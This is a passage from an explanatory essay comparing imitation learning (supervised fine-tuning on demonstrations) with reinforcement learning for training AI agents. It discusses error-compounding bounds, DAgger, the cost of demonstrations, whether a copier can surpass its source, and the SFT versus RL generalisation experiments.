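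Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The developer trains a model on demonstrations, lets it attempt the task, and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the model reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. If the accountant were shown the overwritten figure in B10, they would press undo, and the model would have an example of recovering from that mistake.

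The bound on expected loss for this method is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of two points, the expected loss on the 100-step task is at most about two points instead of 50.5. This assumes that the model errs 1% of the time in the situations its own actions lead to, which may be harder to achieve than the same error rate on the expert's recordings.

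DAgger helps little when mistakes are irreversible, because the added loss from a single mistake, u, can then be as large as the number of steps in the task, T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid error that grows quadratically with T, even if it can query the expert during training.

Expert corrections can be cheaper than new demonstrations, since the expert gives the next action without carrying out the whole task. If an engineer on $120 an hour needed 30 seconds per step, correcting a 100-step attempt would cost $100. But if the model were five hours into a difficult job, the engineer might need much longer to understand what it had done. The developer also needs the engineer again after each round of training.

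### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary imitation can do much better than the quadratic bound. Their result depends on the loss that SFT already uses, which is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so minimising this loss raises the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions.

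Let ρ be the chance that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in an attempt, and R the largest possible score for the attempt. If they never disagree, they score the same. If they do, the model loses at most R, so its expected loss is at most Rρ. The older argument estimated ρ by adding up the errors at each step, which gave Tε. Foster and colleagues instead bounded ρ from the probabilities of whole sequences and obtained

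loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of different policies the model could learn, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. T doesn't appear, although R will grow with T if every step earns points. The result has four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does.
- The model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, |Π| grows so quickly that the dependence on length returns.
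- The expert's policy is among those the model can represent.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

Under these conditions, the two bounds imply different numbers of demonstrations for a task ten times longer with the same acceptable loss.

| What earns points | Older bound | Foster and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the final result | 10 times as many | The same number |
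| Every step | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |

Human experts rarely meet the last condition. Two accountants will fix the same formula differently, and the same accountant may fix it differently on another day. With an inconsistent expert, the worst-case loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step earns points, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with the square of the task's length. The third condition is also doubtful when an expert relies on information the model doesn't have, such as a conversation in a meeting.

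Foster and colleagues tested their result on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained with RL. The imitators' shortfall, as a share of the possible score, didn't grow as tasks became longer. Results on text generation were similar but less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues still expect some instability in practice and acknowledge that expert corrections can help in ways their analysis doesn't capture.

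The difference between the bounds could decide which training method is cheaper. Suppose 300 demonstrations are enough for a six-minute task, and a developer wants to teach one that lasts eight hours, or 80 times as long. If the number of steps also grows 80-fold and only the final result counts, the older bound implies 24,000 demonstrations, which would cost about $52 million at $2,160 each. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, 300 would still be enough, at a cost of about $650,000. The earlier break-even for 1,000 professional tasks was 2,176 demonstrations, so rewards would be cheaper under the older bound, and imitation would be cheaper under Foster and colleagues' conditions. This calculation ignores the fact that longer tasks are usually harder as well.

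An environment can also help an imitator without a grader. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) studies learners that know how their environment responds to each action. Foster and colleagues also cite work in which practising in the environment reduces the number of demonstrations a learner needs for long tasks, even though it can't question the expert. The developer then pays for the environment, E, but not for tasks with verifiers.

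Compounding error is therefore mostly a matter of cost, because more demonstrations reduce it, as do corrections and practice. Reducing it could be very expensive for a long task with inconsistent experts.

### Whether a copier can surpass its source

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can produce competence in many fields but "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important ones. Their first reason is that developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Their second is that human data doesn't contain the theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries that people haven't yet produced.

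Developers can reduce a shortage of data by paying for new recordings. To get a recording of an undiscovered proof, however, they would first have to pay mathematicians to discover it.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the second problem by imagining a model trained on human reasoning from other periods. A model that copied the experts of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that copied the experts of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. More demonstrations from the same period wouldn't have helped either model get past those ideas. People did so by testing them against the world.

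Silver and Sutton give a modern example in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through RL, with a proof checker grading its attempts. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proof suits RL unusually well, however, because a program can check every step. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier RL systems, which mastered games such as Go, didn't carry over from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended problems.

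Perfect imitation would also reproduce the expert's mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues counted it as no improvement on the expert. But developers don't have to use the model to imitate the expert.

Suppose many people demonstrate a ten-step task. Each takes the right action 90% of the time, and their mistakes are scattered among different wrong actions. A person gets all ten steps right about 35% of the time, and so does a model that reproduces their mixture of actions. But if the model always takes the action it assigns the highest probability, it will get every step right and outperform everyone it copied, without any reward. This is how a clone could be less noisy than its demonstrators, as WebGPT's developers suggested.

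Averaging over demonstrations removes only mistakes that most people don't make. If most accountants forget to check for hidden rows, a model that imitates them will most likely skip the check too. A developer can do better by selecting demonstrations, for example by paying ten engineers to speed up a program and copying only the fastest result. A model can also learn from specialists in different fields and combine skills that no single person has. Both approaches cost money, and they can take an imitator past the average demonstrator and sometimes past the best one, but neither is a dependable way to find a method that nobody has demonstrated.

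Rewards don't automatically remove this limit either. Silver and Sutton argue that when experts judge an agent's actions without seeing the consequences, they impose an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't learn strategies that they underrate. This applies to many of the rubrics laboratories buy. The ceiling may still be higher than it is for imitation, since people can recognise better work than they can produce, as WebGPT's contractors did when they preferred the system's answers to their own. To avoid the ceiling altogether, a developer needs a reward that depends on what happens, such as a program's running time or the result of an experiment.

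The limit set by the demonstrator's skill is the strongest support for the capability explanation, but it applies to a narrower range of work than the slogan "a copier can't beat its source" suggests. It matters for research and for strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37, but much less for office work that many people already do well.

### Thoughts that nobody recorded

A recording of the accountant shows her scrolling up before she edits the formula, but not that she was looking for the first row of data. A model could learn from it to scroll before editing, even in a workbook where everything fits on one screen and scrolling is useless.

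If h is the history on the screen, a the expert's action and z a possible line of thought, then

p(a | h) = Σ p(z | h) · p(a | h, z), summed over all z

Supervised fine-tuning on the actions alone makes the model more likely to produce the expert's actions but gives no information about which thoughts led to them. Several explanations can fit every recorded action and still lead to different actions in a new situation. The model also has to produce each action without writing out intermediate reasoning, so it may be unable to work out actions that took the expert several minutes of thought.

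Developers can pay to fill this gap. An expert can explain a recording afterwards, as Kim proposed, or a strong model can write plausible reasons for each action, as in PC Agent-E. Experts often can't explain how they recognised a problem, and the model's reasons may differ from the expert's. Either kind of explanation can still be useful if it teaches the student reasoning that also leads to good actions in new situations.

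*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies a way for the model to find such reasoning itself. The model reads a question, writes a chain of thought and then gives an answer. One possible reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to a known reference answer after writing the chain of thought. A chain of thought gets a higher reward if it makes the reference answer more likely, and training also makes that answer more likely given the chain of thought. Nobody has to write a verifier or record any reasoning.

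The form of the reward matters at the start of training. VeriFree, an earlier method, uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward, so the model learns nothing when that probability is close to zero. A logarithmic reward can still reflect progress. If a better thought raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the probability hardly changes, but its natural logarithm rises by about 6.9.

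A developer could adapt this to recorded expert work by rewarding the model for thoughts that make the expert's next action more likely. The training would use RL, but the objective would still be myopic, because each thought would be rewarded only for its effect on the next action. That is an extrapolation from questions with reference answers, and long agent tasks could be much harder. But it suggests that developers don't have to switch to outcome rewards just because demonstrations leave out the expert's thoughts.

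Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for a machine to think in. They expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ones, but better recordings of human thought wouldn't help a system find them.

### Why checking can be easier to learn than doing

A model can check a route through a maze once it has learned that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze it has to know which way to go at every junction. A few examples might be enough to teach checking, while walking could require examples from all over the maze.

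Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this difference to explain why training on human preferences usually works better in practice with a separate reward model. A developer can train the language model directly on people's choices between answers. Or the developer can train a reward model on those choices, have the language model write new answers, and train it on the reward model's scores for them. The second method can't add information about what people prefer, since the reward model learned only from the same choices, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions.

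The researchers compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of open models. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The direct method took its pairs of summaries from the original dataset. In the reward-model method, which stood in for RL, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest formed the pair. When GPT-4o judged the results, the reward-model method won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same with different amounts of preference data.

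One explanation is that a good reward model is simpler than a good writer, so it takes less data to learn. RL then only has to search among the ways of writing that score well under a simple reward. Two results support this. A reward model much smaller than the language model identified good summaries about as well as one of the same size. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in RL hardly helped, which suggests that the benefit of RL didn't come simply from more training.

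The explanation also implies that the reward-model method should lose its advantage when writing a summary is hardly more complicated than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the reward-model method did only about 1% better. In the second, summaries were scored by their overlap with a human reference summary. A model can't judge that overlap without in effect knowing the reference text, and if it knows the text, it can write it out. The reward-model method had no advantage in this case.

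Checking a solution is easier to learn than producing one when the solution is long and the standard is simple, as with a program that must pass its tests. The advantage shrinks when judging the work requires most of the knowledge needed to do it, as it often does for a legal opinion or a research proposal. Swamy and colleagues expected a larger advantage on long agent tasks but didn't test any. Their experiments also compared two ways of using preferences and didn't compare preferences with demonstrations, although they argue that the same reasoning applies to that comparison.

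Even where the argument holds, it supports the cost explanation. Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap would vanish with unlimited data, because enough examples would teach the model what to write in every situation. With a simple checker, the developer doesn't have to buy those examples.

A checker that runs code or measures a result can also supply information that wasn't in the training data, which is the only advantage of checking that more demonstrations would not remove. For example, demonstrations of an old method can't show that a new one runs twice as fast.

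### Comparisons with equal computing

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on two tasks. They gave supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same amount of compute and tested whether the skills learned with each method carried over to changed conditions.

In the first task, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. In the second task, the model follows directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". The researchers also changed the appearance of both tasks, switching from black cards to red ones and from New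 York to other cities.

The model first went through some SFT, then one copy continued with SFT and another with RL. A program checked each of the RL model's answers and reported any errors, and the model could try again. The scores below are percentages on the changed tasks. For navigation with changed rules, they count individual steps.

| Task and change | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
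| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same kind of demonstrations made the model worse in every row. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model had learned to give compass directions whatever the instructions said.

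But the SFT models trained on only one set of rules, and Chu and colleagues didn't test whether examples covering several sets would have fixed the problem. A developer who bought demonstrations would normally want that variety. Giving both methods equal compute may also have encouraged overfitting, because SFT doesn't generate attempts and can use that compute for many more updates on its examples. The comparison didn't include the cost of producing the examples or the checker, which is close to nothing for a card game.

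RL's gains also depended on repeated feedback. On the text version of the card game, with the same computing budget, RL gained 6.0 points under the new rules when the model could have ten answers checked, but only 0.5 points when it could have one checked. Real work often allows fewer attempts, and the feedback is usually less exact.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's better generalisation to training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT. It also notes that for relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's output can match or beat RL at reasoning. If better-chosen examples are enough, developers can pay to fix poor generalisation too. The study concerns models that interpret images and text, not agents that work for hours.

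### Comparisons with equal spending on data

Methods that use the same amount of compute can differ in cost when people produce the data. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) holds the annotation budget fixed instead of compute, and examines how to divide that budget between written responses for SFT and preferences between responses. It covers text-only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and assumes that prompts are already available and that engineering costs the same for both methods.

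This comparison is closer to the choice that WebGPT's and Llama 2's developers faced, but it leaves out computing, which could matter for larger models, according to the study. In the earlier professional example, computing made up about half of the reward bill, so leaving it out would understate the cost of rewards by almost half. Preferences between written responses are also a different kind of feedback from a program's evaluation of an agent's finished work.

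By the earlier extrapolation, matching the contractors with demonstrations alone would have taken about seven times as much labour as WebGPT's comparisons did, not counting the extra computing that the comparisons required.

The agent experiments of 2026 don't settle the matter, because Yu and colleagues didn't try more SFT at the same cost, and He, Chen and colleagues didn't try human demonstrations. A fair test would give two copies of the same agent equal total budgets for labour, environments and computing. It would also let the imitator's developer choose varied demonstrations and pay for corrections, since the theory suggests these help most.

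### RL often needs imitation first

Chu and colleagues also applied RL to the base model without SFT, using the text version of the card game, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the checker couldn't extract an answer to reward. R1-Zero succeeded without SFT, which Chu and colleagues attribute to its different base model, but it too started from human reasoning, which its base model had learned in pretraining. AlphaProof also started from human proofs.

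Even a poor imitator can be good enough to get RL started. Suppose a task requires ten correct decisions and a model makes each correctly half the time. It will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, too rarely for RL to be affordable. If demonstrations raise its accuracy to 80% per decision, it will succeed about 11% of the time. The model still fails at most attempts, but it now succeeds often enough for RL to have successes to reinforce.

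Too much imitation can be harmful. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to a model after excessive SFT on a card game, the model kept using the card values it had learned in SFT, and RL couldn't restore its performance under the new ones. If this also happens in larger agents, developers have a reason to keep the imitation stage short, or at least varied, even when demonstrations are free.
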